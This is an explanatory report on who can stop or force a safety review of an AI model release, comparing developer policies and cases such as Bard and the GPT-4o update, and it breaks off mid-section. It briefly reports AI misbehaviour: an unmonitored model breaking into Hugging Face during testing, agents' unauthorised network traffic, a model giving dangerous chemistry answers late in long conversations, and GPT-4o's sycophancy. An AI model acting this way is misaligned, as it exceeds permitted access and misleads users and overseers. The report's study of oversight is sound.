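# Letting any single staff member force a safety review before an AI model is released

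## Who decides on a model release and what a forced review would change

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use a model it has trained. At most developers of advanced models, a small group of leaders decides when a model is ready for release. Other employees can advise the leaders or complain to them, but the launch can go ahead in the meantime. Under the alternative, any qualified employee could force a safety review, and the company could not launch the model until the reviewers finished or a set time ran out.

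A gatekeeper is the person or small committee who must approve a release and who alone decides whether it needs more review. An open trigger, by contrast, is a rule that lets any qualified person start a review without a superior's permission. A review started this way is called a forced review because it must take place regardless of what the release's managers think of the concern.

### The stages of a release

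A developer first trains a model by adjusting its internal settings on huge amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Engineers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint becomes the product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into three stages: research, when the model stays in an isolated computing environment; internal deployment, when the company's own staff use it while the company tests and closely monitors it; and external deployment. Employees therefore work with a model before customers do, and some will see behaviour that no tester thought to look for.

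Developers test a model before deciding whether to release it. Capability tests measure what the model could help someone do, such as break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Safety tests measure how well the model's refusals, and the filters and monitoring around it, withstand attempts to get past them. Many developers say in advance which test results would stop a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers with published safety policies, nine of which set conditions for halting a deployment.

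Somebody still has to judge whether the results meet those conditions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the tests before deployment measure only proxies for danger. They can help rule out that a model has reached a new level of risk but cannot establish that it has. Staff add evidence from outside experts and from people who deliberately attack the model, and the company then reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". If it accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

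Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls its written risk assessments Risk Reports, and has a chapter on procedures for writing them and for external review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents even earlier, before they continue a large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

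The last steps before a release are an internal recommendation and a decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a deployment needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These details may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

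Whoever controls a model's release makes two decisions that are easily confused: whether to launch the model, and whether the evidence is good enough to decide on or needs another review. Letting any staff member force a review affects only the second decision.

### One concern under two designs

In an invented case, Mira, an engineer who builds customer-service tools, is trying out a new model six days before its launch. She finds that it sometimes answers dangerous chemistry questions late in a long conversation, giving usable answers in five of twenty attempts. The safety testers had used a checkpoint from three weeks earlier, before a last round of training meant to make the model more patient in long conversations. That older checkpoint refuses all twenty questions. A separate filter, which scans answers before users see them, might catch the five, but Mira cannot check because she has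 no access to it.

If a gatekeeper decides on the release, Mira writes to her manager, who forwards the note to the safety group. The group sent its recommendation to the leadership two days ago. One member replies that the filter probably covers the problem, and the executive in charge reads the reply along with the note. The executive may order new tests or launch on schedule, and no rule requires her to check the filter first or give Mira a reason. No one has to be reckless for this to happen, but the executive who must decide whether five transcripts justify a test also answers for a late launch.

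With an open trigger, Mira submits the same transcripts on a form, which starts a hold. The hold pauses the release until the review ends or a set time, such as five days, runs out. The next morning, a duty reviewer triages her concern, taking a quick first look to decide how much review it gets. It gets two reviewers from outside the launch team. They put her twenty questions to the launch version with the filter switched on and report their findings three days later.

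If the filter stopped every answer, Mira raised a false alarm, which is a triggered review that finds no problem worth changing the release for. The review took two people three days of work, and the launch date holds only because she filed early. If she had filed on the last evening, customers would have waited four days. If two of the answers got through, the executive has the finding in writing and can have the filter repaired, send the model back for more training, or launch anyway. She still decides whether to launch, but she can no longer do so without anyone having checked.

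The reviewers can also be wrong, because they tried twenty questions and the public will try millions. A miss is a harmful problem that no review caught before release, and there can still be many misses when any staff member can force a review.

### Advising, reporting, forcing a review and vetoing

Discussions of staff power over releases often run together four powers that would leave Mira in very different positions.

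Advising means telling the decision-maker what one thinks. Mira's note was advice. An expert committee's recommendation is also advice if the leadership can reject it, even if the committee has a charter and meets regularly.

Reporting a breach means alleging that the company has broken its own rules. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a separate policy on reports of noncompliance with its safety policy and on retaliation, meaning any harm to a person's job or standing because they raised a concern. What staff can report depends on what the rules require. Mira can report a breach if the company promised to test the exact version it launches, but not if it promised only to test "the model", even though her worry is well founded. An investigation may also take place while the product is already on sale.

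Forcing a review with a hold requires no breach. Mira needs a concern that the rule covers, and the release waits while others examine it. Much of the benefit comes from the hold, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it up). A review that ends a week after the launch can only explain what happened.

A veto blocks the release outright. If Mira had one, the launch would wait until she changed her mind, whatever the reviewers found.

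In practice, the power to force a review can become a veto or mere advice, depending on how the hold on a release ends. A staff member who may file the same concern again each time a hold expires effectively has a veto. If an executive may waive the hold when the schedule is tight, the staff member can only advise. A rule therefore has to state how a hold ends, and who can end it, before anyone can tell which power it grants.

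A hold can also be automatic. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a fixed wait before a developer's own staff may use a new checkpoint for anything but safety testing. The wait would be ten days at first, might grow to ninety, and would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. No employee would have to request the delay, which removes the personal risk. A fixed wait gives testers time, but someone must still think to ask the chemistry questions late in the conversation.

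### Where the idea comes from

People who want any staff member to be able to force a safety review of an AI model usually point to stop-work authority in heavy industry, a rule that lets any employee halt work they consider unsafe. Participants in online AI safety forums have asked whether leading AI companies could adopt something similar, and one sympathetic commenter thought the companies were still several steps away from it.

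The comparison with a drilling platform is useful but loose. A worker on a platform can usually point to the danger, and a supervisor can often see within minutes whether the worker is right. The danger in a model release lies in what strangers will do with the product later, and the evidence may be a handful of transcripts. An AI company could easily copy the power to stop work, but it would also need a review capable of settling whether the danger is real.

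Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a related suggestion about the first version of OpenAI's framework, the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which AGORA, a database of AI policies, dates to 18 December 2023. He objected that the framework treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way, so no group below the top could block a launch. He wanted each of the four groups involved to have a veto over risky deployments and an emergency stop that would halt everything until people had had time to think. He cited the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the fatal launch in 1986 but could not prevent it. Both powers would belong to groups, so an engineer in Mira's place would first have to persuade a team.

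*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the problem. It defines control as an ability held by people or bodies that an outsider can identify. They must be able to notice that something is seriously wrong, object to what has been decided, and stop or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those who have this ability must also answer for failing to use it. Under this definition, warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a stop do not amount to control. Mira detected a problem and challenged a decision under both designs, but only the open trigger let her interrupt the release.

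The power to force a review does not help staff notice a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation in May 2026, but that its wider significance became clear only in an audit in July. Giving every employee the power to force a review would have changed nothing during those two months unless one of them had found the traffic strange enough to use it.

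The same authors set four tests for a company that says someone inside it can stop a system:

- It names the person who owns the decision. A committee or a job title will not do.
- It gives the date on which the arrangement came into force, or will.
- It gives a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge or how long the checking took.
- It points to a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or it admits that neither has happened.

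The requirement that the power to stop a release has been used or tested is the hardest to meet with a well-written policy. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untried stop authority "a claim, not a fact", drawing on research into organisations that set up committees and procedures for appearances while the work goes on as before. A company could test a rule that lets any employee force a review by running a drill in which an employee files a concern and an outside observer checks whether the release stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since many stops may mean alert staff or sloppy work earlier on. They put more weight on how many decisions changed after a challenge.

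Their paper proposes this arrangement but has no data on whether it works. They present their fifty precedents, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, as illustrations, not as evidence that a rule from one industry will work in AI. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. They would give the power to halt a release to an independent supervisor inside each AI company, who would not report to the chief executive, rather than to every employee. To protect everyone else, the supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential, and nobody could punish a person for saying no, just as nobody may punish a Toyota worker who pulls the cord that stops the assembly line.

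Of the two legal examples cited, only the US rule for offshore installations provides for stop-work authority. The rule for nuclear plants protects workers who raise safety concerns but does not provide for stopping work.

### Who counts as qualified

If "any qualified person" can force a review, someone has to decide who qualifies. The narrowest option gives this power only to people in certain posts, which would exclude Mira. Rosenbacke and colleagues also use the example of a rocket launch, where mission controllers poll each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The people polled know their systems, and they have to answer, so silence can't be taken as consent.

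A company could instead give the power to force a review to people with relevant knowledge, such as anyone who has tested or trained the model or passed a course in safety review. Or it could give that power to everyone who can use the model before launch, including Mira. Stop-work authority covers all employees. A still wider rule would include contractors and outside assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that developers give independent evaluators employee-like access and clear ways to escalate what they find. An outsider with that access may see as much as an employee does, and doesn't risk losing a promotion at the company.

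Alternatively, the rule can set requirements for the concern rather than for the person raising it. Anyone may file if they attach a transcript, a test result or other evidence that a reviewer can check. This would suit Mira, who had little standing but good transcripts. It would not help someone who has noticed a problem but lacks the access to prove it.

Letting more staff force a review brings in people who see what the specialists missed. It also causes more false alarms, which lead to review fatigue, where reviewers become slower and less careful as reviews pile up. Whichever option a company prefers, it has to decide who qualifies before there is a dispute. If managers can decide six days before launch that Mira does not qualify, they again control whether a review happens.

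### Seven questions for any such rule

Organisations that let staff stop or question work do so in very different ways, and use the same words for different powers. Asking the same seven questions about each organisation makes their rules comparable.

1. Who may trigger a review? The answer may be a few post-holders, every employee, or people outside the organisation.
2. On what grounds? Some rules require a breach or a measurement, and others accept a worry.
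3. What stops? A trigger may halt the whole release, one part of it, or nothing at all.
4. Who reviews, and how fast? Reviewers who work for the manager of the release have the same reasons to hurry as the manager. A slow review makes every hold expensive.
5. Who decides once the review is over? If the person who raised the concern does, the rule grants a veto.
6. What does it cost the person? Retaliation can be a dismissal, but it can also be a dull assignment or a reputation for being difficult.
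7. What counts does the organisation publish? Useful ones include the number of triggers, the share that were false alarms, the length of the holds and the number of decisions that changed. Without them an outsider cannot distinguish a rule that nobody needs from a rule that nobody dares to use.

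## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers let one employee do

At the large AI developers, an employee who sees a danger in a model can raise it with colleagues or report it to a compliance office, often anonymously. None of the published procedures described below lets that employee delay the release while someone investigates. Senior people have the strongest powers to stop work, though at OpenAI an automatic alarm can also stop it during training.

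### The OpenAI rules in force

OpenAI sets out its procedures in several documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) covers who decides on a release. On 28 May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer one refers to it for details of how the company decides on deployments. A separate policy, dated 12 January 2026, covers how staff raise concerns.

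Constantin reported that two events led OpenAI to start rewriting the 2025 framework. The company had concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text is still the best guide to who holds which power.

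These events are evidence both for and against leaving decisions to a few leaders. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The company did pause work on Astra, so leaders can evidently act on a threshold they wrote down in advance. But a written threshold is little help if they misjudge the model. Nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

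### The Safety Advisory Group and the people above it

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and can also ask for a deeper study, in which experts attack the model or outside evaluators run laboratory trials. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group may then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI wants these further steps to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

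The group can therefore ask for more review, but it cannot delay the release until that review happens. The framework lets the company's leadership decide without the group and denies the group any power to "filibuster". Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes every final launch decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and names the group's chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

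The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, so even if Mira, the engineer with the chemistry transcripts, persuaded every member of the group, she would only strengthen the group's advice.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. It can demand information, reverse a decision and order a different course. It has also used its position, which matters because Rosenbacke and colleagues give little credit to a stopping power that nobody has tried. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, cites testimony that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice, and had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review. So a body above the chief executive can slow a release at OpenAI,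 but its members are directors and can act only on problems that reach them.

Reaching them depends partly on the people who run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Under the framework, ordinary employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They may also raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company applies it, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible violations. The summary could help Mira if it identifies the checkpoint the testers used, because she could then point out that the company is about to launch a different one.

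The framework, however, covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold, which is a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Bad medical advice that injures people one at a time would probably not meet either threshold.

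The April 2025 revision also gave less priority to safety drills and more to having people continuously attack the company's models and safeguards. Those attacks may well find more weaknesses in a model than an annual exercise would, but they do not test whether a junior engineer's warning six days before a launch would reach anyone who will stop the release.

### What happens when an OpenAI employee raises a concern

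The widest channel is for staff concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken rule or a minimum number of deaths. OpenAI's examples include harmful outputs, weak safeguards and gaps in the process for testing or launching a model. Mira's transcripts and the bad medical advice would both qualify easily.

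OpenAI prefers staff to raise a concern first with the people doing the work, because judging it takes a lot of context. If that fails, or if employees are uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance team at any time. Compliance also runs the Integrity Line, a reporting service that takes anonymous concerns and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. The line has existed since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

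At OpenAI, Compliance logs the employee's concern and reviews it with subject experts. They check whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are already involved, or they may take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation and warns that some employees will not be fully satisfied with the outcome.

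The outcome of Mira's case depends on what "sufficient" means. The executive in charge of her launch is the right person to decide, and she has read both Mira's note and the reply that the filter probably covers the problem. Compliance can close the matter there if the word is read narrowly. On a more generous reading, the experts would object that she is relying on a guess, because nobody has run the twenty questions through the filter. Compliance would then escalate, and the Safety Advisory Group might ask for the test.

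Either way, the reviewers examine how the company is making the decision. They don't have to examine the model. The policy also doesn't mention holding the release during the review, so if Compliance needs a week, Mira gets her answer the day after the launch.

OpenAI has no deadline for reviewing safety concerns either. Compliance helps to ensure "timely consideration" and tells an anonymous reporter when the review is over. When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within thirty. In certain cases, including retaliation, it may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

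OpenAI's explanation is that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so there may be no one at fault. That is a fair reason not to handle every safety concern as an investigation, but it doesn't justify leaving out a time limit, because a concern about an upcoming release loses most of its value once the model launches.

An employee can get the fuller process by alleging an *intentional* violation of the company's AI safety policies, which OpenAI classes as misconduct. This gives employees a reason to allege intent even when they doubt it. Mira thinks her colleagues tested an old checkpoint because they were busy. To get investigators and a timetable, she would have to accuse them of breaking a rule on purpose, and she would lose the policy's protection if she knew the accusation was false.

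OpenAI's written policy forbids dismissal, demotion and harassment in response to a concern, as well as subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It still allows honest feedback and performance management, so disputes are likely. A poor appraisal three months after a concern, for example, could be either honest or a punishment. Anonymity helps less when the evidence is specific. If someone submitted twenty conversations with a customer-service tool, suspicion would fall on the few engineers who build it. An employee weighing these promises will also look at recent events. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026, and they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

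The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives employees a second route, through incident response. OpenAI lists escalation by employees among the ways it may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints. Staff triage the report, decide how severe it is and notify the relevant teams, who can investigate and contain the problem. OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. A final round of training that weakens a model's refusals sounds like such a reason. But OpenAI runs these evaluations "from time to time" and at its own discretion, so Mira can suggest one but cannot require it.

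### Vetoes and automatic pauses during training

OpenAI has gone further with training than with releases. On 28 September 2026 it published initial guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

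*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's internal checks. The team that wants to start or continue a large reinforcement learning run writes a safety case. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.

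The dissent report addresses a problem that the concerns policy does not. A person who objects to a launch usually has to volunteer, and may suffer for it later. Under the guidelines, someone is assigned to look for flaws, so the dissenter needs less courage and the team cannot ignore the result. But the company decides who looks and when, so an engineer outside the review who notices something odd gains no new power.

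The vetoes are stronger than any power the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. They belong to a few senior people, who all have reasons to want the run to continue. But giving each of them a separate veto reduces the risk of groupthink, because one unconvinced leader can stop the run. OpenAI also wants to make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case, and to count safety in performance reviews.

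OpenAI's automatic pause comes closest to a trigger that any employee can use. Its monitoring system raises alerts while a model trains, and if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the set time, the run pauses without an executive's approval. Constantin reported in August that the system checks every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

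The company already lets software alarms cause a pause without a manager's approval, while an unanswered message from an engineer does not cause one. It also accepts a large, permanent bill for catching problems early through those alarms. Opponents of a staff trigger might object to unapproved pauses and to that kind of spending, but the company has already accepted both for software.

Another OpenAI rule might give staff some leverage. When a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI is to immediately activate its plan for pausing all the affected runs. Any engineer might find such a hole, and in 卜's account the rule applies regardless of the finder's rank. But someone still has to accept that the hole could invalidate the case, and if that person is the leader of the run, the leader can still prevent the pause.

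These guidelines concern training runs, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. The main change for releases came on 18 November. OpenAI now requires a review before a model passes from research to use by its own staff, and another before it goes to the public. These reviews take place whether or not anyone is worried, so employees don't have to risk asking for them. But they happen at fixed points, so if the reviewers finish ten days before a launch and Mira makes her discovery four days later, she must again rely on the concerns policy.

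### Anthropic's reports of noncompliance

Anthropic's arrangements centre on the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who looks after the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, receives reports that the company has broken it, and informs the board of breaches that pose a material risk of catastrophe. Having a named post makes it easier to know whom to ask, but the person who receives a complaint about a release may have approved that release. To address this, Anthropic had reports about the officer's own conduct go to members of the board.

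Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, and in February it updated its separate policy on reports of noncompliance. An employee with a concern can start with an informal conversation, which may easily clear up a misunderstanding. If the concern remains, the employee can file a formal report, which the company investigates. Serious cases go to the board. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, also lists escalation of high-risk cases to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

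Anthropic's process is firmer than OpenAI's review of safety concerns but covers less. It handles reports that the company has breached its own safety policy, so the investigator can compare what the company did with what it had promised, and someone has to reach a finding. The process doesn't cover dangers that the policy permits, however serious they are.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses from the first year of its policy, including a set of evaluations it had completed three days late. That breach was probably harmless. Mira's discovery, by contrast, could be dangerous without being a breach, if the policy allowed testers to use an older checkpoint.

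Filing a report does not start a hold either. The 2025 policy committed the company to investigate reports and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" on those it substantiated. That action could include postponing a launch, but the company would decide this at the end of an investigation, and the model might already have launched by then.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

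The other large developers also rely on senior committees or executives, and their reviews usually begin with a test result. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" needs a response plan, which governance bodies approve. The company's safety plan, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, names these bodies as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An employee's worry about behaviour that no test measures would not start this process.

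Amazon's February 2025 framework works in much the same way. The team that runs the tests reports a crossed threshold to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team reviews the evidence, then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Both frameworks let a designated person or group decide whether the evidence is already good enough, a choice they would lose if any employee could force a review.

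xAI's framework of August 2025 puts more weight on going outside the company. It provides for protecting employees who tell government agencies about an imminent threat to public safety. That may matter a great deal in an emergency, but a doubtful result in five of twenty conversations is not one, and an agency could hardly settle it before the launch.

Microsoft set a precedent before the frontier frameworks existed. Its 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* requires a product team to report a planned system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if the system meets the definition of a "sensitive use". The definition covers systems that could affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The team must report such a system even if its manager considers it safe. Managers therefore can't decide whether a review takes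 place, which is part of what a forced review is meant to achieve.

At Microsoft, a product's intended use triggers the review, and the product team makes the report. A fault found by an employee on another team does not trigger a review. Microsoft's February 2025 framework for its most capable models instead offers that employee the usual channel for raising concerns, with the option of anonymity and a ban on retaliation.

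The table puts the seven questions to the three best-documented procedures.

| Question | Concern raised by OpenAI staff | Veto over an OpenAI training run | Noncompliance report at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | Anyone working for the company, including contractors | Each senior leader who reviews the safety case | Any member of staff |
| On what grounds? | A good-faith concern about harm | Doubts about the safety case | A possible breach of the safety policy |
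| What stops? | Nothing | The training run | Nothing automatically |
| Who reviews, and how fast? | Compliance with experts; no deadline | A dissenter from another team, then senior leaders | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the report concerns the officer |
| Who decides afterwards? | The existing decision-makers, unless Compliance escalates | Any one reviewer can refuse | The company, with notice to the board in serious cases |
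| What does it cost the person? | Retaliation is forbidden and anonymity available | Reviewing is part of the job | Retaliation is forbidden and anonymity available |
| What does the company publish? | No commitment to publish counts | Findings on serious misalignment incidents | Some past lapses |

The freedom to raise concerns is separate from the power to stop work. Almost anyone at OpenAI can raise almost any danger, but doing so does not stop work. A few leaders can stop a training run, but nobody below them can make them review it again.

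### Grades for speaking up

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Among other things, they looked for a culture in which staff can speak up. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

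The second figure is more useful here because it shows that companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's practices, but that on many points none of them had an adequate practice to adopt. One of those points is letting a single employee trigger a safety review that puts a release on hold.

These grades measure what companies have written. A developer whose staff speak frankly scores badly if its written policy is thin, and a developer can score well with a good policy that its employees are too frightened to use. The study also came out before OpenAI revised its policy on raising concerns in January 2026 and Anthropic made changes in February, so its grades for speaking up are already out of date. The number of concerns raised, the time taken to handle them and the number of decisions changed would be better evidence, but OpenAI's policy does not promise to publish these figures.

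### How far OpenAI's policy is from a forced review

OpenAI could give its staff this power by adapting its existing channel for raising concerns. The channel is open to everyone who works for the company, accepts concerns on broad grounds, and has a team that brings in experts. Three changes would turn it into a forced review with a hold. The experts would have to test the concern itself, as well as ask whether the right people know about it. They would need a deadline, and the release would have to wait until they finished or the deadline passed. The chief executive would still make the final decision, and the board's committee could still reverse it.

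The hold is the most burdensome part. Because OpenAI's grounds for raising a concern are so broad, a contractor who dislikes the tone of a model's answers could delay a launch as easily as Mira could. OpenAI would have to triage concerns or hold releases only for a narrower list of them. Anthropic's grounds are narrow enough for a hold, but it would have to broaden them because they exclude many of the dangers a hold is meant to catch.

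A company could try this alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they examined began as a single rule, applied at a single point, that one party adopted without waiting for others. A developer could start with one kind of release, such as publishing a model's weights, because mistakes there are hardest to undo and a few days' delay matters least by comparison.

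## Staff doubts at Google and OpenAI that did not lead to a hold

Google and OpenAI have both gone ahead with models that some of their staff doubted. Staff had doubts before a public launch at Google in 2023 and at OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI staff noticed odd behaviour in 2026 while the company was still training and testing research models. Letting any single staff member force a review helps in such cases only if someone thinks the doubt is worth raising and the review can find the fault.

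### Google's Bard, March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red" to catch up. Jen Gennai ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles. She told her staff that faster releases might require compromises. She said products would still need a full score on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

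Google asked employees to try its chatbot, Bard, shortly before launching it. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, includes some of their responses. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably get someone badly hurt or killed. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

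Staff who assessed the risks also had doubts. In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. What happened to their document is disputed. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprinted *New York Times* report, cites two people familiar with the process who said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

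Gennai told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

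Her reply explains why she might remove a recommendation, but it contradicts the claim that she made the risks look smaller. Only comparing the two versions of the document could settle whether she did. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, an unnamed former employee later gave much the same account as the *Times*'s sources. Since all these people are anonymous, the former employee may be one of those sources, in which case the later account adds no independent support.

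Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Soon afterwards, an Associated Press reporter spent several hours with it and described some very good answers, some errors and a chatbot that warned users about its own limits (Liedtke, 2023, *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test*). Neither the Bloomberg nor the *Times* report describes anyone harmed by following Bard's advice. Google said that it had limited the launch because of the internal debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president, later denied at an antitrust trial that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* treated her denial with open disbelief.

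Staff were clearly willing to raise their doubts about Bard, and anyone could find the fault by asking it how to land a plane. But letting any one of them force a review might have changed little, because Google had already held one, in which two specialists reached a clear conclusion. If the *Times*'s sources are right, the process failed when Gennai, the head of the reviewers' own group, rewrote that conclusion before the leaders saw it. She could have done the same to a forced review if her group had carried it out. A rule that sent the reviewers' report to the leaders unedited, with her objections attached, would probably have done more good.

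A hold could still have produced better evidence. The "worse than useless" note might not have passed triage, since it reads as a complaint about quality rather than safety. The scuba answers would have been stronger grounds for a hold, because a reviewer can repeat the questions, count the dangerous replies and suggest which topics to block. But employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive flaws in a product the company called an experiment. If they did think so, they would probably still have launched after seeing the count, with a delay of about a week.

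Letting any employee force a review might have made more difference to Google's other products. Two employees said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary at the time, except for research papers, Google Cloud and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Staff worried about a product outside those areas could ask the ethics team for help, but they could not make the product's managers wait for it.

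### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

The doubt at OpenAI two years later was much vaguer. The company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran an A/B test to compare how a small number of users responded to them. Users preferred a version called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

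Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to the new model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that some of these testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off". According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (a model's tendency to please users by flattering them and agreeing with them) during this testing, because some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

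Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than forty current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* and heard of a more definite warning. They reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a finding in the test. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

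OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model. The company's post-mortem uses "we" throughout and does not name who made the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and that the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

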